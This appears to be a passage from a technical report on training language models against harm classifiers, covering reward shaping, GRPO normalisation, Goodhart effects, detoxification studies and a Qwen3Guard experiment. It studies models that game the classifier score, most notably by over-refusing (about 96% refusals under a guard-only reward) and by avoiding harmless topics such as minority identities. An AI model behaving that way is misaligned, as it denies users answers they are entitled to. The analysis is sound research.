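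For example, a set of 100 responses might contain 99 harmless ones with a log-odds of −5 and one harmful one with a log-odds of 3. A developer who averages the log-odds and then converts the average to a score gets 0.0072. If the log-odds of one harmless response falls to −500, that score drops to 0.00005, although the harmful response has not changed. Converting each log-odds to a score before averaging gives about 0.016 in both cases.

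A bounded reward also has a drawback, which Kwa and colleagues illustrate with a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward gives it no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Some outputs can likewise be far more harmful than others, but because the score doesn't measure severity, neither a penalty on it nor a logarithm would give working instructions for a weapon more weight than an insult with the same score.

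### Saturating rewards

Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), takes the reward model's score $r$ for a response, subtracts the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reference model's response to the same prompt, and applies the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The result, $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. By default, PAR averages this over ten reference responses, though using one worked about as well.

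They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference comparisons. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. These are the win rates on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length:

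| Reward | Win rate after one pass |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid (described below) | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The clipped reward did no better than the raw one, even though it has a limit at any given moment. This is probably because the limit rises with the running mean, so the policy never reaches a level where further increases stop being rewarded. When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass, the win rate declined for the rescaled reward but stayed high for PAR.

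They also compared the reward model's estimated preference with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two agreed reasonably well up to an estimate of about 0.8, but higher estimates were a poor guide to quality. This is a reason to stop rewarding extreme scores, and much the same reasoning applies to very low harm scores.

But these experiments are about general quality and helpfulness. Fu and colleagues used the "helpful" part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset for their tests on other models and algorithms. PAR made no clear difference for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training before quality drops.

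Applying PAR to a harm score takes some care, because centring on reference responses changes where the reward levels off. Let $r$ be the log-odds that a response is safe. The sigmoid of $r$ alone is $1-s$, which is flat at the floor. With a reference response, and with $o = s/(1-s)$ for the odds of harm, PAR becomes

$$\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{o_{\text{ref}}}{o_{\text{ref}} + o}$$

If the reference response scores 0.001, a new response that scores 0.001 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores 0.00001 gets 0.99. Scores below 0.001 now account for almost half of the reward's range. At $a = 10$, the response at 0.00001 gains a factor of about 134 over the one at 0.001, compared with an advantage of 1% under the raw score.

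In Fu and colleagues' experiments, centring helped because the policy started where the sigmoid was steepest, so it learned quickly. A chat model that is already mostly harmless would also start at the steepest point, but in the part of the scale where it has the least to learn.

The log-sigmoid reward has the same difficulty. Zihao Wang, Nagpal and others proposed it in *Transforming and combining rewards for aligning large language models* (2024). As Fu and colleagues describe it, the formula is

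$$\ln \sigma\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}^{(0.85)}$ is the estimated 85th percentile of the reference responses' rewards. If $r$ is the log-odds of safety and the reference value is zero, this is just $\ln(1-s)$. With the 85th percentile, it levels off only among responses as good as the reference model's best 15%. Suppose that this percentile corresponds to a harm score of 0.0001. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 then still earns 2.2, a third of what a drop from 0.9 to 0.01 earns. A developer who wants either method to level off earlier can centre it on a fixed score at which labellers do find harm.

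### Dividing by the spread of a group

In the calculations so far, $a$ was the same for every prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, in effect changes it from one prompt to the next. GRPO has no critic. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

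$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If we ignore it and let the reward be $-s$, four responses with harm scores of 0.0008, 0.0009, 0.0010 and 0.0011 have advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four responses with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get the same advantages, so training pushes just as hard on a difference of 0.0003 as on a difference of 0.6.

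Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as dividing $a$ in the earlier formula by it. A nominal $a$ of 10 becomes about 45 for the second group and about 89,000 for the first. These values are only a local approximation, since the standard deviation changes as the policy does. But 89,000 is far above the 4,650 at which a penalty on the raw score would start to treat 0.001 and 0.00001 very differently. The effective $a$ grows as the scores in a group move closer together, so the flat reward near zero no longer stops the optimisation.

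The division also makes the choice between $-s$ and a logarithm less important. With $-\ln s$ as the reward, the first group's advantages are 1.39, 0.40, −0.49 and −1.29, almost the same as with $-s$, because any smooth reward is nearly linear over such a narrow range and GRPO removes its slope.

Programmers include the constant $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero, but it can matter more than the form of the reward. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.000001, the largest advantage in the first group is 1.33. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the largest advantage is 0.71, or only 0.13 for scores ten times smaller. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can therefore determine how far down the scale training keeps optimising.

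A single harmful response in a group largely determines the advantages. If one of eight responses scores 0.9 and the others score around 0.001, the harmful one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets about 0.38, with differences of only a few thousandths among them. But such groups are rare. At a harm rate of 0.8%, about 94% of groups of eight contain no harmful response if harm is spread evenly over prompts, and the share is higher if the harm is concentrated in a few prompts.

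Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain when dividing by the group's standard deviation hurts. They treat a reward as true utility $f$ plus noise with variance $\tau^2$, so the variance within a group is about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. GRPO's division scales this total to 1 for every prompt. If the responses to a prompt hardly differ in utility, nearly all of the scaled variance is noise, and it affects training as strongly as real differences in utility do on other prompts.

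They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with a learned quality score as the reward. Leaving out the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. That fits their explanation, since such a reward has almost no noise to amplify. A harm score near zero is more like the quality score than the mathematics reward.

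*RAGEN-2* offers related evidence from language models acting as agents in puzzles and other tasks. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, sorted prompts by the variance of the rewards within each prompt. Even where the variance was close to zero, they measured substantial gradients from the task reward, with almost no useful signal in them. (Elsewhere they describe these gradients as nearly vanishing. Their main theory predicts this, but it leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

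Wang and colleagues then trained separate models on different quarters of the prompts for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The model trained on the quarter with the most variance solved 21.1% of the puzzles, compared with 11.0% for the quarter with the least variance and 12.9% for the full set. This comparison tests the choice of prompts, not the division itself, but it suggests that low-variance prompts can harm training as well as waste computing time. With harm scores, selecting prompts by raw variance would mostly select groups that contain at least one high score.

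Fu and colleagues found that PAR helped less under GRPO than under PPO, which they attribute to GRPO having no critic for extreme rewards to destabilise. GRPO's division may be another reason, because a saturating reward shrinks the differences between very good responses and the division enlarges them again. For Llama-3.1-8B under GRPO, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% during training. PAR reduced the decline but did not prevent it, and the win rate ended near 62%.

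Without the division, the largest advantage is 0.00015 in the first group of four and 0.3 in the second. This restores the effect of the floor as long as a KL penalty outweighs such small advantages. Without a KL penalty, the Adam optimiser can undo the correction. It divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so after enough batches with only tiny gradients, its steps return to their ordinary size.

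Safe/unsafe verdicts avoid the problem completely, because in a group of eight "safe" responses every advantage is zero. With a KL penalty and a large $a$, the best policy is the reference model with the "unsafe" responses removed, regardless of how the near-zero scores are spread. However, most groups then give no training signal, and improving a response from 0.95 to 0.6 doesn't change the reward. The cut-off also matters a lot, because harmful responses just below it count as fully safe.

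### Averaging over the worst responses

Developers who care mainly about rare harm may prefer to minimise the average score of the worst responses, say the worst 5%. At first, responses in the near-zero band don't affect this average. If 8% of responses are harmful and score close to 1, the worst 5% are all harmful, and lowering the score of any other response doesn't change the average.

Once fewer than 5% of responses are harmful, other responses fill the rest of the worst 5%. At a harm rate of 0.8%, the worst 50 of 1,000 responses include 8 harmful ones and 42 from the near-zero band. Those 42 may be among the worst 50 only because they mention medicine or crime.

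Minimising the average of the worst 5% is equivalent to minimising

$$t + \frac{1}{0.05}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(s - t,\, 0)\right]$$

over both the policy and $t$. The best $t$ is the score that only 5% of responses exceed. Responses below $t$ cost nothing, and above it each increase in the score costs 20 times as much as it would in an ordinary average. While 8% of responses are harmful, $t$ is close to 1. When the harmful share drops below 5%, $t$ falls into the near-zero band.

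Suppose it falls to 0.006. At $a = 10$, a response at 0.009 then has its probability multiplied by $e^{-10 \times 20 \times 0.003}$, or 0.55, relative to a response at 0.006. An ordinary average would multiply it by 0.97. The pressure on harmful responses is still far greater, but the objective has begun to move the policy away from harmless text that the classifier scores slightly higher. This shift happens without any adjustment by the developer, once training has removed most of the harm that the classifier can detect. Using the worst 1% instead of the worst 5% postpones the shift until the harmful share falls below 1%.

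## Estimating how much of a further reduction is error

When training lowers harm scores that are already near zero, part of the reduction may reflect less harm. The rest is error that the optimisation has selected for, an effect known as regressional Goodhart. A simple model gives the size of each part, and a developer can estimate its main parameter from labelled responses.

### The shrinkage rule

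Let $T$ be the true log-odds that a response is harmful, and let the classifier's log-odds be $S = T + E$, where $E$ is error. Assume that $T$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. To find out what $S$ reveals about $T$, choose a number $\lambda$ that makes $T - \lambda S$ uncorrelated with $S$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(T - \lambda S,\; S) = \sigma_T^2 - \lambda(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

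Because $S$ and $T$ are jointly normal and $T - \lambda S$ is uncorrelated with $S$, the two are also independent. The expected true gain (the fall in $T$) is therefore $\lambda$ times the observed gain (the fall in $S$), where $\lambda$ is the signal's share of the total variance.

Suppose the signal share is 0.8 for the raw output of an untuned model, which ranges from harmless to vile, and 0.05 for a chat model whose responses are nearly all in the near-zero band. In both cases, selection lowers the classifier's log-odds from −5 to −7, so the score falls about sevenfold, from 0.0067 to 0.0009. The true log-odds falls by 1.6 for the untuned model, which cuts the odds of harm by a factor of five, but by only 0.1 for the chat model, which cuts them by about 10%.

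The same classifier becomes a worse guide as the model improves, because the responses differ less in harm. This happens even if the classifier is no noisier for the chat model. If its errors have a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, the two shares correspond to standard deviations in true harm of 2 and 0.23.

Selecting from more samples doesn't raise the share of the reduction that is real. If the chat model's log-odds have a total standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 lowers them by 1.77 on average and best-of-1,000 by 3.24, but the true log-odds fall by only 0.09 and 0.16. The KL divergence from the reference model, which is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for best-of-n, rises from 1.8 to 5.9.

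A developer can estimate $\lambda$ from the labelled bins described earlier. Under the model, when harm is rare, the logarithm of the harm rate changes by $\lambda$ for each unit change in the classifier's log-odds. In the invented table of 8,000 labelled responses, this slope is about 0.9 between the first two bins, 0.4 between the next two and 0 between the last two. The 0.4 figure is very uncertain because it depends on only eleven harmful responses. As before, the developer should estimate the slope by comparing responses to the same prompt.

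Comparing two classifiers is an easier way to estimate $\lambda$. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their log-odds equals $\lambda$. But classifiers often share errors, which makes the estimate too high. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on datasets published by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer.

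Under this model $\lambda$ is never negative, so pushing on scores at the floor is wasteful but doesn't increase harm.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, is the historical baseline for measuring this effect. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

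The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

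The proxy score rises roughly linearly with $d$, and they attribute the gap between its slope and $\alpha$ to the regressional effect. If the proxy score rose by 1 for each unit of $d$ and $\alpha$ were 0.6, 40% of its early gain would be error. The ratio of $\alpha$ to the proxy's slope is the signal share from the shrinkage rule. They attribute most of $\beta$ to the extremal effect, because under the shrinkage rule the gold score could never fall while the proxy score rose.

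Larger proxies and more data led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that training in $k$ rounds, with new labels collected before each one, would raise the gold score after reinforcement learning by $\beta d \ln k$ if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same. The new labels would offset some of the later decline but recover none of the regressional loss.

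This experiment had no floor. Near the floor of a harm score, true harm has little room to fall, so $\alpha$ should be small. Reducing the signal share from 0.8 to 0.05 would divide $\alpha$ by 16 if the proxy's slope stayed the same. If $\beta$ also stayed the same, best-of-n would peak at 1/256 of the original KL divergence. Whether $\beta$ stays the same is an open question, so this calculation is only a reason to expect an early peak.

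### When the error depends on how harmful the text is

The conclusion that optimisation at the floor is merely wasteful depends on the assumption that error and true harm are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. For jointly normal variables with signal variance $a$, error variance $b$ and covariance $c$, the share becomes

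$$\lambda = \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

They also assume that the signal varies more than the error, which guarantees that $\lambda$ is positive. A share of 0.05 breaks this condition. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.95$, $\lambda$ is negative when $c$ is below −0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.23 between error and true harm. At a correlation of −0.5, $\lambda$ is about −0.075, so lowering the classifier's log-odds by 2 would raise the odds of harm by about 16%.

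A negative correlation means the classifier tends to underrate the more harmful responses. This is plausible for a chat model that has already had safety training, since the harm that remains is disproportionately the kind that earlier classifiers missed. For example, a fluent answer with a wrong drug dose may score lower than a clumsy but harmless one that mentions an overdose. The correlation may or may not be as strong as −0.23, so it has to be measured for each model and classifier.

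The effect of further optimisation also depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look only at the cases with the best measured values. They call Goodhart's law weak if the measure is no longer correlated with the goal among these cases, and strong if the correlation is negative. Their examples with a bounded goal are the most similar to reducing harm, because no response can be better than harmless. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal improves at first and then stays level however much further the measure rises. If they follow a power law, which makes very large errors more common, the goal improves, then declines to where it would have been without any optimisation.

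Both examples assume that the error is independent of the goal, so even in the second one over-optimisation only cancels the earlier gains. Without independence, it can leave the goal lower than it was before optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every value of the goal, but extreme errors are most common where the goal is worst. As optimisation gets stronger, the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a related example in which the goal falls to its minimum, and falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. How error and goal are related can therefore matter more than how often extreme errors occur. A raw harm score has bounded errors, which rules out these limiting cases, but a logarithmic reward can have unbounded errors.

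### False alarms as harm becomes rare

Error can also depend on the subject of a text, and this matters more as harm becomes rarer, because more of the flagged texts are then harmless. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 5,000 of 100,000 responses are harmful, it flags 4,500 of those and 950 harmless ones, so 83% of the flagged responses are harmful. If only 100 are harmful, it flags 90 of those and 999 harmless ones, so 8% of the flagged responses are harmful.

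Many models raise more false alarms than that. Hu found that general-purpose language models acting as moderators flagged between 5.7% and 85% of harmless items. Two of these models flagged a harmless statement that a person made about themselves. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Hu's test set includes harmless prompts written to look dangerous. Dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more of the harm outside the categories their documentation covers.

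As training proceeds, false alarms make up a growing share of the remaining high scores, because the policy can't choose its prompts and some prompts have no relevant answer with a low score. If a user asks for an insult, the policy can easily lower the score by giving a harmless reply. But if a user asks about the history of gay marriage and the classifier gives every relevant answer 0.4, switching to another relevant answer doesn't lower the score. The reward depends only on the score, so a harmful response and a false alarm to the same prompt still get the same reward if their scores are equal.

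Stronger pressure can still lower these scores if the policy can avoid the subject. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses to the question about gay marriage drift into general remarks about family life and score 0.01. With a penalty on the raw score at $a = 10$, where $a$ is the ratio of the weight on harm to the weight on KL, their share grows to 33%. At $a = 20$, it grows to 96%, and the average score for this prompt falls from 0.40 to 0.03. None of that drop is a reduction in harm, and most users no longer get an answer to their question.

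### Detoxification in practice

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found both a real reduction in toxicity and a growing share of false alarms. They worked at DeepMind with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a large collection of web text called C4, and tried three interventions:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed documents whose Perspective score was above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
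- **Filtering the output.** They drew up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If there was none, they kept the one with the lowest score.
- **Steering.** A method called PPLM (plug and play language models) adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, guided by a toxicity classifier.

They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, drawing 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. The "probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scores above 0.5:

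| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvements on such low scores would mean much, so they had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. The average human rating improved along with the average score, so much of the reduction was real. But for continuations that scored above 0.75, human ratings differed from Perspective's scores, and differed more as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, people rated most of these continuations as not toxic. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

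The way Jigsaw scales the score may be part of the reason. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalises it against a dataset that is half toxic. If 1% of a model's output is toxic, an output that scores 0.75 has only about a 3% probability of being toxic.

The training filter also made the model worse at predicting text. At the strictest threshold, its loss (the average negative log-probability per token) was about the same as that of a model less than a third of its size. Loss rose more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' terms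 for two groups of dialects.

The difference between the two dialects also suggests error in the score. After filtering, Perspective flagged a toxic continuation for 22% of the prompts in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters gave the two groups of continuations similar average toxicity scores, 0.02 and 0.04 respectively. The remaining gap may therefore be mostly classifier error, though the human averages are imprecise because they come from 100 samples per group.

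But a small increase in loss doesn't rule out topic avoidance. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a share $\epsilon$ of samples raises the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. A filter that accepts 10% of samples can therefore add at most 0.023 per token on a text of 100 tokens, even if it rejects every mention of female actors. The KL divergence for such a filter is also at most 2.3, so a modest KL divergence doesn't prove that the policy still covers every subject.

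*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports similar effects in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, with four detoxification methods. One of them, PPLM, multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute some of the increase to the difference between tweets and the news-site comments they trained the methods on.

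They also varied the strength of GeDi, a method that steers the output with a second, smaller language model. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with the original model's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but every detoxified model tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African-American English.

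### Why models avoid harmless topics

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language. Much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so words for minority identities are also more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones. A classifier trained on such data learns to give higher scores to the dialect and to the identity words.

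This is mainly a combination of regressional and causal Goodhart effects. The classifier already overrates sentences about gay people before any optimisation, so a developer could find the error in an ordinary labelled sample. Selecting for low scores then favours text without that error, as in the shrinkage rule. The effect is also causal because removing identity words lowers the score but leaves any abuse in place.

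Extremal error probably matters less, because tweets and encyclopaedia sentences about minorities are not unusual text. Some extremal error is still likely, because Perspective was trained on forum comments rather than language model output, as Welbl and colleagues note, and some of the GeDi continuations that Xu and colleagues print are nonsense.

Errors tied to a topic also do more damage than the shrinkage rule suggests. If errors were unrelated across texts, the policy could learn little from them that carried over to new prompts. But when thousands of texts about the same group share an error, the policy can learn simply to avoid the group. True harm may not rise, but the model becomes less useful to the people it avoids mentioning. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

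### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Welbl and colleagues' experiment with a current model. The closest study, *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026), compared 450,000 completions of phrases such as "Women can" and "Men can" across 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Clusters of completions about sexual violence were common in the early models but had disappeared by GPT-4. At the same point, the ratio of topic diversity in completions about women to that for men fell from 0.91 to 0.58. GPT-5 mentioned breast cancer in none of its completions about women but in 7% of those about men, and that 7% had an average Detoxify score of 0.005.

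Wyer and colleagues conclude that discrimination has changed form rather than declined. The narrower range of topics resembles the earlier findings, but the breast cancer result may have a simpler explanation. People often write "Men can get breast cancer" to correct a misconception, but few would write the same sentence about women. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of training on a harm score, because the models differ in many other ways.

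Other studies suggest that identity words still affect how models respond, while the findings on dialect are mixed. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity. The models refused disproportionately often when the original targeted a nationality, religion or political ideology. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that models became more defensive when users stated their identity explicitly, but almost never refused when the instruction was in a dialect. This is almost the opposite of older classifiers' tendency to flag dialect. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety measures adjusted its style to African-American English more than the standard version did, so safety training doesn't always increase the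 difference in how models treat dialects.

The 2021 experiment would now be difficult to repeat exactly. Perspective API still operates as of October 2026, but it will shut down in December, and Jigsaw planned to handle requests for access only until February. Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective since 2021 without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts with a later version of Perspective and found 49% fewer toxic prompts. A developer who compared a new model's scores with the 2021 figures could therefore mistake a change in Perspective for an improvement in the model. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which will allow some comparisons between classifiers after the shutdown but can't provide scores for a new model's output.

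## Recognising refusals, bland text and text unlike the classifier's training data

The classifier's false alarms about identity words are common enough to appear in an ordinary sample of labelled responses. Stronger optimisation can also push the policy towards responses that were very rare at the start of training, where extremal Goodhart effects can arise. An ordinary sample contains too few of these responses to check whether their scores are right.

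### A rare group with the lowest scores

Suppose a model's responses fall into three groups (the figures are invented):

- 1% are plainly harmful and score 0.9.
- 98.9% are ordinary and score 0.001. Of these, 0.3% are harmful.
- 0.1% are in a blind spot of the classifier. They score 0.00001, lower than all the others, but 20% of them are harmful.

Best-of-n keeps the lowest-scoring response, so it returns one from the blind spot whenever the n draws include one. It returns a plainly harmful response only if all n draws are plainly harmful. The true harm rate is therefore

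$$H(n) = 0.2\,(1 - 0.999^n) + 0.01^n + 0.003\,(0.999^n - 0.01^n)$$

| n | Average score | Share from the blind spot | True harm | True harm if the blind spot is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.2% | 0.35% | 0.31% |
| 16 | 0.00098 | 1.6% | 0.61% | 0.30% |
| 64 | 0.00094 | 6.2% | 1.5% | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 63% | 12.8% | 0.11% |

At n = 2, selection has already removed nearly all the plainly harmful responses. Increasing n further therefore mainly raises the share of responses from the blind spot. The true harm rate falls by almost three-quarters and then rises to almost ten times its starting value, while the average score falls at every step. Under the shrinkage rule, by contrast, extra selection is wasteful but never increases harm.

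A random sample of 2,000 responses from the starting model would include about two from the blind spot, and in two out of three such samples none of those would be harmful. A developer who sampled by score would find the problem easily, because about 20% of responses scoring below 0.0001 would be harmful.

The floor gives no protection here, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, however small the differences between them. A penalty on the raw score does better. With $a = 10$ (the weight on harm divided by the weight on KL), the blind spot's share stays at 0.1% and true harm falls to 0.32%. With $-\ln s$ as the reward, true harm is 2.1% at $a = 1$ and 18% at $a = 2$.

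Now suppose the responses in the blind spot are harmless but useless, such as a canned apology. The classifier is then right to score them low, and true harm keeps falling with n, as the last column of the table shows. But at n = 1,000, 63% of users get one of these responses.

### Training on a guard's verdict alone

Something like this happened when the Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, to resist harmful requests. The team used only the harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes direct harmful requests and jailbreaks. It then removed the prompts whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe, which left 13,700 samples for thinking mode, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

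The team compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is the one described earlier: 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise, with "controversial" counted as not safe. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score from a separate reward model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2. If $x$ is the prompt, $t$ the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $h(x,y)$ the helpfulness score, it is

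$$r_{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe response can score at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. Even for a harmful request, the highest-scoring response is a helpful one that the guard accepts, such as a safe alternative.

The team judged safety with Qwen3-235B, a much larger chat model, and WildGuard, so that the guard used in training did not also grade the model. WildGuard also identified the refusals. Arena-Hard, in the last column, is a benchmark of difficult general requests.

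| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking, before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
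| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe by making it refuse, but the model's 96.6% refusal rate doesn't mean that it had become useless. The test set contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't break down the refusal rate. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused at least 135 of the benign ones, or 64%. If it covers only the harmful prompts, many of the refusals were appropriate.

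The Arena-Hard results suggest that the collapse was mostly confined to prompts that look harmful. The model's win rate fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%, which would be very unlikely if it had refused 96.6% of ordinary requests. In non-thinking mode, its scores on mathematics and science questions didn't fall.

In non-thinking mode, WildGuard rated 1.9% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe, a 95% reduction from the starting model, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe, a 74% reduction. Part of the gap between the two judges existed before training, since Qwen3-235B was also stricter on the starting model. The hybrid formula may also have contributed, because it appears to penalise only the label "unsafe". The model could therefore have learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" and a strict judge rates unsafe.

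WildGuard is the more independent of the two judges, because a Qwen3-235B model helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. A stricter judge may find harm that the other one misses, or it may raise more false alarms. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined a similar disagreement in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, where they trained chat models against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability of a fixed label. Two annotators labelled 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final labels marked only eight of them harmful, but the annotators often disagreed, and at least one of them considered a third of the responses harmful. The hybrid model's responses have no human labels, so its true rate of unsafe responses could be near either judge's figure.

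### An extremal effect or an omitted goal

For the guard-only model, both judges agreed with Qwen3Guard that the responses were safe. WildGuard's agreement is weak evidence by itself. As Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, point out, its training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts and labels none of them harmful. But Qwen3-235B agreed, and it is hard to see how a plain refusal could help anyone to do harm. (A refusal can do harm by withholding urgent information, for example from someone who asks about an overdose. A judge that looks only for harmful content won't count that.)

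So the guard was right about harm. The loss was in usefulness, which the guard-only reward leaves out.

One can still argue that this is an extremal effect. If a good response is both harmless and useful, a lower harm score usually goes with a better response as long as many answers are dangerous. This relation breaks down at the lowest scores, which belong to refusals. In some training runs, response quality also rises and then falls, as one would expect from an extremal effect. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model trained with AI feedback but no helpfulness data performed best at about step 250 and then became somewhat evasive, while a model trained with helpfulness data did not become evasive.

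However, refusals made up 12.9% of the starting model's responses in non-thinking mode, and they make up half of the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data, so a guard doesn't have to extrapolate to score them. A perfect harm classifier would also give refusals its lowest scores, so neither more labels nor a better guard would have prevented the collapse.

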